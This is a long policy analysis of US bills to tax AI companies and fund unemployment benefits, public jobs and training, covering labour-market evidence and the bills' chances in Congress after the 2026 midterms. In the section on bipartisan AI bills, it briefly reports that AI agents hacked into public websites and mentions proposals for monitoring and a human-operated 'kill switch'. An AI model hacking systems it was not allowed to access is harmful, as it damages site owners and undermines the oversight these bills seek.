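Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI companies to pay for jobs. On 6 August 2026, he introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044) in the House with two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. Ro Khanna of California joined them two weeks later. The bill went to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee.

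Large AI companies would calculate their tax in two ways and pay the higher amount. The starting rates would be 2 percent of the value of the tokens and 3 percent of revenue from AI services, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Casar told the *New York Times*, in an interview that TaxProf Blog excerpted, that the revenue calculation would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining what counts as a token.

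At these rates, most companies would probably pay the tax on revenue. A company that sold $10 billion of tokens at their market value would owe $200 million under the token calculation and $300 million under the revenue calculation. The token figure would be higher only if the company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its revenue, which might happen if it gave many of them away through a free chatbot.

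Both rates are percentages of a dollar value, so Casar's tax avoids a problem with Kelly's AI-usage tax, which could become a much larger share of the price as AI got cheaper. According to Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that runs an open-weight model itself would also owe the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to decide why the company had adopted AI, which the rest of the tax doesn't require.

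The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, modeled on the New Deal agency that employed millions of people in the 1930s. The new agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care, housing and infrastructure. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, the jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours a week, health coverage comparable to that of federal employees and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money could go to existing federal training programs.

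Representative Casar considers cash and training inadequate substitutes for work. In the *Times* interview, he called a small universal basic income "dystopic" and compared relying on job training alone to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". Unlike Kelly, he also wants the tax to discourage layoffs. He wrote in an opinion article for the *American Prospect* that the tax was meant "both to slow down job loss" and to fund the jobs program.

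The starting rates would pay for few jobs. If each job cost $75,000 a year in wages and benefits, a million would cost $75 billion. A 3 percent rate would raise that much only if AI companies had $2.5 trillion in taxable revenue. Casar would address this by raising the rates as unemployment rises, using a measure called U-4 that counts people who have given up looking for work as well as those still looking. In Casar's announcement, Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, defended the low starting point. She said the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses are wrong, and the country will need the money if they are right.

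Kelly and Casar share some prominent supporters. Randi Weingarten and Gene Sperling joined Casar's press call seven weeks before they endorsed Kelly's bill, and Weingarten's union formally backs Casar's, so their support for Kelly's bill doesn't mean they prefer it to Casar's. Ramzanali also spoke in favor of Casar's jobs program.

Casar's bill is also closer than Kelly's to a tax suggested by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. Osmonbekov reported that Amodei suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from using AI models, with the government redistributing the money, and called this a "reasonable solution to the problem". Casar's tax on revenue would start at the same rate, but its rate would climb with unemployment, which Amodei didn't suggest. Anthropic didn't respond when asked whether it supported the proposed taxes.

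Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, was planning a tax on AI companies' revenue as early as February. According to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026), the tax would pay for retraining with a living stipend and health benefits, and help state and local governments employ displaced workers.

### Wyden: longer unemployment benefits

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026. His cosponsors are Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. Three policy groups endorsed it: the National Employment Law Project, the Economic Security Project and Employ America. Wyden's announcement, the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), calls the text a draft, though some news outlets reported that he had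 introduced the bill.

Wyden wants to repair the unemployment system for everyone, whatever caused their layoff. States would have to meet new minimum standards for benefits, and more kinds of workers would qualify. People outside the system, such as gig workers, could receive a separate jobseeker's allowance. Benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, compared with the usual maximum of 26.

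Much of this comes from an earlier bill that Wyden sponsored with Bennet. According to Senator Bennet's summary (2025), extra weeks of benefits would begin automatically as unemployment rose, so workers wouldn't have to wait for Congress to pass an emergency extension. The main addition for AI is a program called Transition Wages. Blake reported that workers who lost their jobs to technological change could receive up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained, though she also cited a Roll Call description of income support lasting up to two years.

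Kelly's bill would pay larger benefits, while Wyden's would pay benefits for longer. For a worker who had earned $1,200 a week and lives in a state that pays $450, Kelly's guarantee would provide $900 a week for 26 weeks, or $23,400. Wyden's extension, if in effect, would provide the same total over 52 weeks at $450 a week, before any increase from his minimum standards. A worker who found a job after three months would receive $11,700 under Kelly's bill and $5,850 under Wyden's, but one who needed a year would have no benefits for the last six months under Kelly's bill.

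A separate draft bill from Wyden would charge data center operators an excise tax and take away several of their tax breaks, including research credits and bonus depreciation, which lets them deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. He first proposed this in an August paper, which Becker (2026) reported on in *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*. Warren has called for taxing AI companies partly on the energy their data centers use.

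Kelly's bill keeps the benefits and the taxes together. Separating them lets a senator who opposes the data center tax vote for the benefits, but Congress might then pass the benefits without a way to pay for them.

### Warner and Hawley: data centers and disclosure

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* in July with no cosponsors listed. Like Kelly's bill, it would create a federal fund for workers, but Warner rejects one of Kelly's main financing methods. His text calls for a charge tied to AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly". For five years, companies would lose bonus depreciation on equipment in AI data centers, and the extra tax would go to the fund.

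This would raise money quickly, though some of it would come from later years' revenue. A company that buys $10 billion of servers and deducts the whole cost at once saves $2.1 billion in tax at the 21 percent rate. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years (a simplification of the real schedule), it would save $420 million a year. The government would collect $1.68 billion more in the first year and $420 million less in each of the next four, so the total would be the same. If the fund kept the early money, the rest of the federal budget would bear the later losses.

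Warner would spend more of his fund on employers than Kelly seems to intend. Companies could receive grants for keeping workers, moving them to new jobs or helping them leave on reasonable terms, if they consulted workers and reported what they did. The fund would also pay for individual training accounts and for training designed with local industries. Workers wouldn't have to prove that AI had caused their problems. The Labor Department would prioritize groups such as the unemployed, recent graduates facing weak hiring, and people in occupations exposed to AI.

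A board with equal numbers of appointees from business, from labor, and from government and education would recommend how to divide the money. But the fund could spend only what Congress appropriated each year, whereas Kelly had called for mandatory spending in his roadmap. A future Congress could therefore cut funding for Warner's programs without repealing the law.

Senator Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* nevertheless argues that the country "cannot afford to wait until workers have already been displaced" to prepare. His case for the fund is that if the tax code helps companies build data centers, the government should also help the workers whose jobs may change as a result.

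Senator Mark Warner's bill with Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, is much more modest. Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs connected to AI and the Labor Department to publish the results. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) added that the reports to the department would also cover new hires.

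Senator Josh Hawley is calling for information, but he does not doubt the danger. In *Hawley, Warner to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Revealing Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), he said AI was already replacing Americans and cited projections that it could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a House version in June 2026 with Jacobs and James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate.

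Some members of both parties would rather pay employers to train people. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed a tax credit worth 30 percent of what a company spends on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year.

### The plans side by side

| Plan | Who pays | In what form | What starts the spending | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | The largest technology companies | Three new taxes | Passage of the bill, with a $30 billion advance | Unemployed workers, trainees, people in service jobs, small businesses |
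| Sanders | Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts | New shares equal to half the company | A yearly decision by Congress, up to 5 percent of the fund's value | The whole population |
| Casar | Large AI companies | The higher of 2 percent of token value or 3 percent of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Passage of the bill, with more money as unemployment rises | People hired for public jobs, some trainees |
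| Wyden | Data center operators, under a separate bill | An excise tax and the loss of tax breaks | Passage for the new minimum standards, 8.5 percent unemployment for 52 weeks of benefits | Unemployed workers, including gig workers and people retraining |
| Warner | Companies that equip AI data centers | Loss of bonus depreciation for five years | A yearly decision by Congress | Workers facing job loss, trainees, employers that keep or retrain staff |
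| Hawley and Warner | No new tax | Reports to the Labor Department | No aid to workers | Lawmakers and the public, through better information |

Kelly's bill has the widest range of programs and is the only one in the table to tax advertising, but it doesn't do the most for any single group. Wyden's would cover people that ordinary unemployment insurance excludes, and Casar's would guarantee that the money created jobs. Sanders's would reach people who had never lost a job, so it is more a way of sharing AI's wealth than a response to layoffs.

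### Whether to wait for the job losses

All of these sponsors want Congress to act before unemployment rises, but they differ on how much it should spend before then. Kelly would start his taxes and programs immediately. Casar's plan would start small and expand automatically. Wyden would improve ordinary benefits now but save the longest-lasting ones for a crisis.

The case for spending early rests partly on how slowly the unemployment rate rises. The recession that followed the housing crash began in December 2007, but the national rate didn't pass 8.5 percent until March 2009, fifteen months later. Someone laid off near the start could have used up 26 weeks of benefits long before the rate reached an 8.5 percent threshold. Wyden's bill may add fewer weeks at lower rates, but any threshold leaves out people who lose their jobs before the country reaches it.

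A national threshold can also miss serious losses in a few occupations. If AI put a million people out of work, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points. The rate was 4.3 percent in June, and roughly seven million more people would have to be unemployed for it to reach 8.5 percent. A city that depended on call centers could suffer severe job losses while the national rate stayed low.

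Supporters of early action add that many of the repairs are worth making even if AI destroys few jobs. The National Employment Law Project concedes in *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* that widespread AI job losses haven't happened, but points out that bipartisan commissions have recommended basic improvements to unemployment insurance since 1980. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favors strengthening the safety net now for people who lose a job for any reason. These are good arguments for higher benefits and wider eligibility, but weaker arguments for a new tax on AI, because Congress could pay for unemployment insurance with ordinary taxes.

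The case for waiting begins with uncertainty about whom AI will hurt. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* warns against designing programs for early-career workers and then discovering that mid-career workers needed the help. It opposes "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and favors a safety net that can respond to any kind of shock. This criticism applies more to Kelly's service-to-career grants and training programs than to his unemployment guarantee.

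*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, the research organization GovAI's review of bipartisan bills, warns that overreacting could send money to the wrong places and that preparing too little could leave workers without support. It also questions whether Congress could expand pilots, grants and employer tax credits quickly enough if AI's effects came faster than those of earlier technologies.

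People who receive larger unemployment benefits usually take somewhat longer to find a job. Kroft and Notowidigdo, in *Should Unemployment Insurance Vary with the Unemployment Rate?* (2016), found that this effect was weaker when unemployment was high, presumably because there were fewer jobs to find. Raising benefits to 75 percent of former wages would therefore discourage job searching more at 4 percent unemployment than at 9 percent.

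However, laid-off workers lose a great deal even in good times. Davis and von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) used decades of earnings records to follow men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. Over the long run, these men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if they were laid off when unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. The larger loss supports Wyden's extra weeks in a downturn, but the loss in good times is a reason not to make everyone wait for a downturn to get help.

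Tying the taxes to unemployment is harder to defend than tying the benefits to it. Under Casar's bill, AI companies would pay a higher rate after a banking crisis or an oil shock they didn't cause. The bill would also raise a business tax in a recession, when most economists would advise against it. If AI had caused the job losses, though, AI companies' revenue would probably be growing, so they could more easily afford the higher rate.

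Kelly's AI Horizon Fund could build a reserve for bad years by collecting taxes in good ones. But it would begin in debt to the Treasury, and its programs would start spending at once, so it might have no reserve for some time. A sensible compromise would raise the minimum benefit and fix the states' systems immediately, add weeks of benefits automatically as unemployment rises, and expand training only where it has worked. Kelly could add such a schedule to his bill.

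### What the evidence shows so far

How much time Congress has depends on whether AI is already taking jobs. The simplest evidence is what companies say when they announce layoffs. A 2025 report by Representative Valerie Foushee, cited in her June statement (2026), counted 54,694 job losses that year in which companies mentioned AI, out of more than 1.1 million announced cuts. That is about 5 percent of the cuts, and roughly the number of people American employers lay off or fire on an average day.

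These counts depend heavily on whether executives choose to attribute layoffs to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, had counted only about 17,000 cuts attributed to AI or automation in the first nine months of 2025. In Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive*, the firm's senior vice president, Andy Challenger, said companies had avoided blaming AI for fear of a public backlash, but some might now want to justify their AI spending to shareholders. A state labor department that asks employers about AI on official layoff notices said in the same article that none had named it. The total could therefore rise because AI was replacing more people or because more executives wanted to show they were using it.

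Announcements also omit jobs that companies leave unfilled. If an insurer with 100 claims clerks loses 15 percent of them each year to retirement and other jobs, and AI lets it operate without replacing them, it will have about 61 clerks after three years without having laid anyone off.

Researchers can detect this kind of change in payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. They compared occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13 percent relative to the others, even after the researchers accounted for changes that affected each company as a whole. Employment of older workers in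 the same occupations didn't show a similar decline.

Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found almost no effect in Denmark. The study surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, pay and hours had not changed noticeably for workers who used chatbots compared with those who didn't, and the researchers could rule out average effects of more than about 2 percent. The study provides less evidence about people whom employers never hired. Both studies also cover a period before companies had the much more capable AI systems of 2026, so neither is a good guide to what happens next.

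Weak hiring of young people may have causes other than AI. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet, cited New York Fed data showing that unemployment among young college graduates averaged 5.5 percent over a year. Apart from the pandemic, that was the highest sustained level since the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. The figure doesn't separate the effects of AI from those of high interest rates or overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic.

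#### The July hearing

On 29 July 2026 a Senate labor subcommittee heard from four witnesses who mostly expected AI to change people's tasks more than cause mass unemployment. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told senators the early evidence "does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss". She said the data on young workers in fields exposed to AI looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown might have begun before the major generative AI models came out.

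Ken Clark, who runs the Indianapolis workforce group EmployIndy, was more worried about people losing the early-career jobs where they gain experience than about the total number of jobs. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes hiring based on skills, said a company that automates the demanding parts of a job may save money at first but leave nobody ready to become a supervisor.

Four witnesses can't represent all expert opinion. The hundreds of economists who signed July's appeal for immediate action thought the matter more urgent than the witnesses did, and groups like Clark's would benefit from more spending on training. But the witnesses' account fits the payroll evidence reasonably well. If they are right that AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, Kelly's most expensive provision, a guarantee of 75 percent of a worker's former wage, will miss many of the people affected,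 because graduates who have never had a job have no former wage.

Sperling emphasized Kelly's paid service jobs because they would help those graduates. Wyden's jobseeker's allowance might also help them, since the earlier version covered people entering the labor force for the first time, according to Bennet's summary.

### Kelly's bill for better statistics

Kelly has also tried to improve the evidence on AI's effects through the AI DATA Act, a bipartisan bill with Jim Banks and Todd Young that would update several Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys. According to Kelly, these include the monthly survey of job openings, hires, quits and layoffs; a survey of how Americans spend their time; and long-running studies that follow the same people through their careers.

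The monthly survey could show whether employers in exposed industries were laying people off or hiring fewer. The long-running studies could show whether displaced workers found jobs as good as the ones they lost, though that would take years. The Census Bureau would also have to ask businesses about AI and their workforce every quarter for ten years. Each year, the departments of Labor and Commerce would combine the results in a public report.

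Erika McEntarfer, who later endorsed Kelly's tax bill, complained in her statement supporting the AI DATA Act that the country was spending billions on AI and "virtually nothing on measuring its impact" on workers. Two other former heads of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erica Groshen and William Beach, also supported the AI DATA Act. Groshen served under President Obama and Beach took office under President Trump, so the bill has support from appointees of both parties.

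Banks also has a data bill with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. Their AI Workforce PREPARE Act would set up a research hub at the Labor Department, develop ways to measure which tasks AI could automate, and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and two Republicans, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, are cosponsors. The disclosure rule would have the same problem as layoff announcements.

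At the July hearing, Palagashvili suggested a more reliable method, which was to link businesses' reports of their AI use to records of their hiring and pay. Researchers could then compare, for example, insurers that began using AI in 2026 with similar insurers that didn't, and see which ones stopped hiring claims clerks. She also wanted employers to include each worker's occupation in the wage records they already file. Without it, the records can show that an insurer has fewer employees but not whether it lost clerks or managers.

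## The bill's prospects in Congress

The Make AI Work for Americans Act will almost certainly expire on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Kelly can reintroduce it in the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. But President Trump could veto it until January 2029, and Democrats won't have enough seats to override a veto on their own.

### Where the bill stands

Roll Call reported on 25 September 2026, the day after Kelly introduced the bill, that it had no cosponsors. Other senators can cosponsor it until the Congress ends, so that number may have changed. The article didn't mention a companion bill in the House.

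A lack of cosponsors on the first day isn't unusual for an ambitious tax bill, and Bernie Sanders also introduced his alone. But Kelly has recruited cosponsors quickly before. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, Republicans Jim Banks and Todd Young both signed on to his AI DATA Act on 10 June 2026, the day he introduced it. That bill pays for surveys, which are much easier for a senator to support than three new taxes a few weeks before an election.

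Kelly has very little time to pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January. Republicans control both chambers until then, and Congress usually spends December on government funding and other must-pass bills. If the bill hasn't become law by then, it expires, and Kelly would have to reintroduce it under a new number and sign up cosponsors again. He could also revise it at that point, for example by replacing the AI-usage tax or adding the revenue estimate that was missing when he first introduced it.

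### What the midterms changed

Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that they took seven Senate seats from Republicans, who had held a 53–47 majority. Democrats will have 54 Senate seats in January. Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026) reports that they won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their best result in decades.

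Control of the committees that write tax law will also change. Ron Wyden of Oregon will replace Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, as chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. In the House, Richard Neal of Massachusetts has won a 20th term and is in line to lead the Ways and Means Committee for the second time, according to *House Ways and Means Chairmanship Puts Richard Neal at Center* (Bramwell, 2026).

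A committee chair decides which bills get a hearing and a vote, so Kelly's bill is much more likely to get either under Wyden than under Crapo. Wyden wants technology companies to pay more tax and unemployed workers to get more help. But he has written his own bills on both subjects, and neither subject was at the top of the list he gave reporters after the election.

Wyden's first priorities are health care and tariffs. In OPB's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026), he promised immediate legislation to restore health insurance subsidies and lift a new work requirement for some adults on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The day after the election, *Sen. Wyden outlines Democratic Finance Committee agenda for upcoming Congress* (Elmer, 2026) summarized his written agenda, which emphasizes affordability and oversight of corporations.

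Those plans could compete with Kelly's for money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that extending the insurance subsidies for ten years would cost $350 billion. With one year's share of that, about $35 billion, the AI Horizon Fund could give more than two million unemployed workers the $15,600 top-up in the earlier example. Wyden hasn't said how Democrats would pay for the subsidies, though he suggested higher taxes on the very rich. If Congress agreed to tax technology companies, many Democrats might prefer to spend the money on health care rather than reserve it for workers, as Kelly's bill would.

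House Democrats have also put other issues first. NBC10 Boston's *With Democrats retaking House and Senate, Mass. lawmakers eye leadership roles* reports that Democratic leaders plan to focus on affordability, and that Neal said the party should have "a positive agenda" instead of leading with impeachment. In the same report, Jake Auchincloss, who sponsored the 50 percent tax on digital advertising, named the war with Iran and the tariffs as his priorities. When the Reason Foundation criticized Kelly's roadmap in 2025, it pointed out that Democrats wrote such plans while out of power and might change their priorities once they regained it.

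### The route through Congress

#### Committee

The Senate normally sends a bill to the committee that handles its main subject. The Make AI Work for Americans Act belongs in the Finance Committee, which has jurisdiction over both its three taxes and its increase in unemployment benefits. Sanders's tax on AI companies went to Finance, according to BillTrack50. Kelly's AI DATA Act went to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, according to *A bill to authorize certain labor market data collection activities* on wtfvote.us.

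Kelly doesn't sit on the Finance Committee. Wyden, Sanders, Mark Warner and Elizabeth Warren all do, and each has a different idea of how AI companies should pay. Committee chairs often combine several members' bills into one, so some of Kelly's proposals might advance without the others. Wyden could, for instance, use his own tax on data centers to pay for Kelly's increase in the minimum unemployment benefit.

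A House version would probably go to the Ways and Means Committee for its taxes and the Education and Workforce Committee for its worker programs, as Greg Casar's AI tax bill did.

#### The House's right to go first

The Constitution requires "all bills for raising revenue" to start in the House. A senator can introduce a tax bill, but if the Senate passes it, the House can send it back.

Senators often get around the requirement that revenue bills start in the House by taking one the House has already passed and replacing its entire text through an amendment. In 2009, Senate Democrats took a House bill about tax credits for military homebuyers, deleted its contents and inserted what became the Affordable Care Act. Kelly's supporters could do the same with any suitable House tax bill.

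Kelly might also argue that the rule doesn't apply to his bill. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a law raising money for a particular program, rather than for the government in general, isn't a bill for raising revenue under the Constitution. The AI Horizon Fund is a particular program with its own taxes. But the House decides for itself which bills to send back and interprets its rights broadly, so finding a House sponsor would help Kelly more than making this argument.

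#### Sixty votes in the Senate

Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before the Senate can vote on the bill itself. With 54 seats, Democrats would need six Republicans even if every Democrat voted to end debate. One of the Republicans most likely to join them, Susan Collins of Maine, lost her seat in the election. She had voted with Democrats more often than most of her party.

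Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority. They would give up a protection they may want when they are next in the minority, and they would get few new laws in return while Trump is president.

#### The president's signature

Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, that would be 290 representatives and 67 senators. With 258 votes in the House and 54 in the Senate, Democrats would need 32 House Republicans and 13 Senate Republicans to join them.

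In a podcast interview published the day before the election, Trump said, "I'll become Mr. Veto," and added that "at some point we'll probably make deals." NPR concluded that the Democrats' agenda might serve mainly as a message for the 2028 campaign.

### Could reconciliation help?

Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by simple majority. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution, which instructs particular committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts and doesn't need the president's signature. The committees then write the changes, and the Senate debates the bill for at most 20 hours before voting. Democrats would need 51 votes because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie against them, so they could lose no more than three of their 54 senators.

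The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, strictly limits this procedure. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its main purpose. The Senate's nonpartisan parliamentarian advises on whether the objection is valid. If it is upheld, keeping the provision takes 60 votes. The table applies the rule to Kelly's bill as news reports describe it, so the bill's exact wording could change the answers.

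| Part of the bill | Effect on the federal budget | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| The three taxes | Raise revenue | Very likely |
| Benefits of at least 75 percent of wages | Increase spending | Probably, if the fund pays, but less certain if the bill orders states to pay |
| Grants for training, service jobs and small businesses | Increase spending, if the bill itself provides the money | Probably, if the budget resolution instructs the committees responsible for them |
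| The council that oversees the fund | Very small | Doubtful, especially the rules on who its members are |

A similar distinction applied in 2021, when Democrats used reconciliation to extend a $300 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits, which was plainly spending. The parliamentarian advised against including a $15 minimum wage because its effect on the budget was incidental to its effect on employers. A rule about what states must pay unemployed workers falls somewhere between these two cases.

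The bill creating Kelly's grants would also have to fund them. Congress often authorizes a program in one law and funds it later through appropriations bills. An authorization alone spends nothing, so it wouldn't survive an objection. Kelly said in his roadmap that he wants mandatory spending, which would help meet this requirement.

The Byrd rule could cause more trouble because it also bars a reconciliation bill from increasing the deficit in years beyond the period the budget resolution covers, usually ten years. Suppose the three taxes brought in $20 billion in the eleventh year and the fund's programs cost $25 billion. The $5 billion gap would break the rule, and Kelly would have to raise the taxes, shrink the programs or end some of them after ten years. Nobody can tell whether his bill has this problem without an official estimate of what the taxes would raise.

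If Congress dropped the council from the bill, supporters would lose part of their case for it. Randi Weingarten and other union leaders praised the bill for giving workers a voice, and the council is the only part known to give labor a formal role. The fund could operate without a council, but a federal department would then decide how to divide the money.

Reconciliation would avoid the need for 60 Senate votes, but the president could still veto the bill. In January 2016, Republicans used the procedure to pass a repeal of much of the Affordable Care Act. President Obama vetoed it, and the House failed to override the veto. Republicans had expected this and passed the bill partly to show what they would do with a president of their own party. Democrats could use Kelly's bill in the same way in 2027 or 2028.

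### What Trump and other Republicans have said

Trump's clearest recent statement on AI is a September 2026 Truth Social post, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He said China would do nothing to hold AI back, and predicted that AI and data centers would be an economic engine "Bigger than Oil, Gold, Diamonds, or even the Internet".

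In his floor speech, Kelly described the president's position more broadly, saying that Trump had called Americans' fears a hoax and a "sick conspiracy" and that the White House was "actively lobbying against regulation", O'Sullivan reported. Kelly's reading is fair enough, since Trump's post dismissed "all other things bad" along with the end of humanity. But Trump was writing about catastrophe and regulation, and he didn't discuss unemployment benefits or taxes on technology companies.

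Trump's position on the government collecting money from the AI industry is less clear than his views on regulation. He has proposed government stakes in AI companies, and his administration has sought a share of Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China. Wyden and Neal began investigating the Nvidia arrangement in November, according to the Senate Finance Committee. Trump therefore seems willing to let the government profit from AI when he negotiates the terms himself, but that doesn't mean he would sign a Democratic bill that sets permanent taxes and reserves the money for a Democratic senator's programs.

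House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules, and signaled that the House wouldn't act on AI before recessing until after the election. Like Trump, he was talking about regulation. Johnson will lose control of the House schedule in January, when Hakeem Jeffries of New York is likely to become speaker, so his opposition will matter less than it did when Kelly criticized him.

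Senate Republicans don't all agree on AI. In the summer of 2025, Ted Cruz of Texas tried to use a reconciliation bill to discourage states from regulating it. He tied the provision to federal broadband money, which satisfied the Byrd rule, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) described a series of AI bills that followed, some on safety and some on job losses.

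Fewer Republicans have shown interest in taxing AI. Josh Hawley sounded open to the idea before Kelly's bill existed, while Mike Rounds opposed it. Most Republicans in Congress have signed the pledge to oppose tax increases that the advocacy group Americans for Tax Reform has circulated since the 1980s. Crapo's committee still promotes the party's 2025 tax law as the "Working Families Tax Cuts". A Republican who voted for Kelly's taxes would have to explain the vote to primary voters who expect tax cuts.

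Colgren (2026), in *2026 Midterm Elections Shift Control of Congress, Reshaping Tax Policy Outlook*, expected the change of control to limit the prospects for sweeping tax legislation and leave openings for narrower bipartisan measures. Kelly's bill is sweeping. In June, Roll Call called Sanders's tax bill unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress. Democratic control removes that obstacle, but the president can still veto legislation.

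### AI bills that both parties support

Republicans and Democrats have worked together on AI more often than on most subjects, especially after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly in September about the dangers of the companies' products. By then, members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

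Solender describes several bipartisan efforts. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want a federal program to test and monitor AI systems. They pressed congressional leaders for a vote after AI agents hacked into public websites. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to include a "kill switch" that a person can operate. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, have a broader regulatory bill. They circulated an earlier draft in June as the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

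The two parties have cooperated on AI and jobs mostly by supporting efforts to gather information, as they did with Kelly's AI DATA Act. Warner's Workforce Transparency Act would set up a voluntary system for companies to disclose how AI affects their workforce. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists it among bills on workforce development. The bill gained a Republican cosponsor within a week, according to The Lobby News' *S. 4476 · 119th Congress · Senate*.

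These bills would impose duties on AI companies or collect data about them, but they don't rely on large new taxes. Republicans can support them for the sake of national security or good statistics, so their support is weak evidence of how many Republicans would vote for the AI Horizon Fund.

Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, two Republicans who had been willing to work with Democrats on AI and jobs, lost their seats in the midterms. Both had cosponsored the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. Their defeats gave Democrats two more votes for their own bills.

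A sudden rise in unemployment could change Republican minds faster than an election. Solender notes that Congress now tends to pass large bipartisan bills during or after crises. Kelly's best precedent is the March 2020 relief law, which added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. The Senate passed it 96–0 and Trump signed it. For many workers, those benefits were more generous than the ones Kelly proposes.

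But Congress borrowed the money in 2020. If AI caused mass layoffs in 2027, Republicans might well accept higher unemployment benefits, the most expensive part of Kelly's bill, and still refuse the taxes that would make technology companies pay for them.

### What the polls measure

Polls show that many Americans worry about AI's effect on work, but the best-known poll questions don't cover Kelly's proposed taxes. According to Roll Call, Gallup found in August 2026 that 27 percent of respondents worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete in the near future, with younger workers the most concerned. In Gallup's earlier surveys of employed adults, the figure was 15 percent in 2021 and 22 percent in 2023.

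The rise is large, but nearly three-quarters of workers still weren't worried about their own jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, almost 80 percent of Americans said protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. The results probably differ because people were answering different questions. Someone can think AI threatens other people's jobs and want the government to help them without being worried about their own.

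Polls on corporate taxes come closer to what Kelly proposes. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, 63 percent of adults said tax rates on large businesses should go up, and Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say so. Pew asked about tax rates in general and did not mention AI or how the government would use the money.

The wording of a poll question about taxing AI could easily change the result. A poll would probably find a big majority in favor if it asked whether "the largest technology companies should help workers who lose their jobs to AI," and less support if it asked about "a new tax on the use of AI, which companies might pass on to customers." Both questions describe part of Kelly's bill fairly. A useful poll would give each description to a random half of the sample and ask about each of the three taxes separately, since people may like a tax on profits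 but dislike one on usage.

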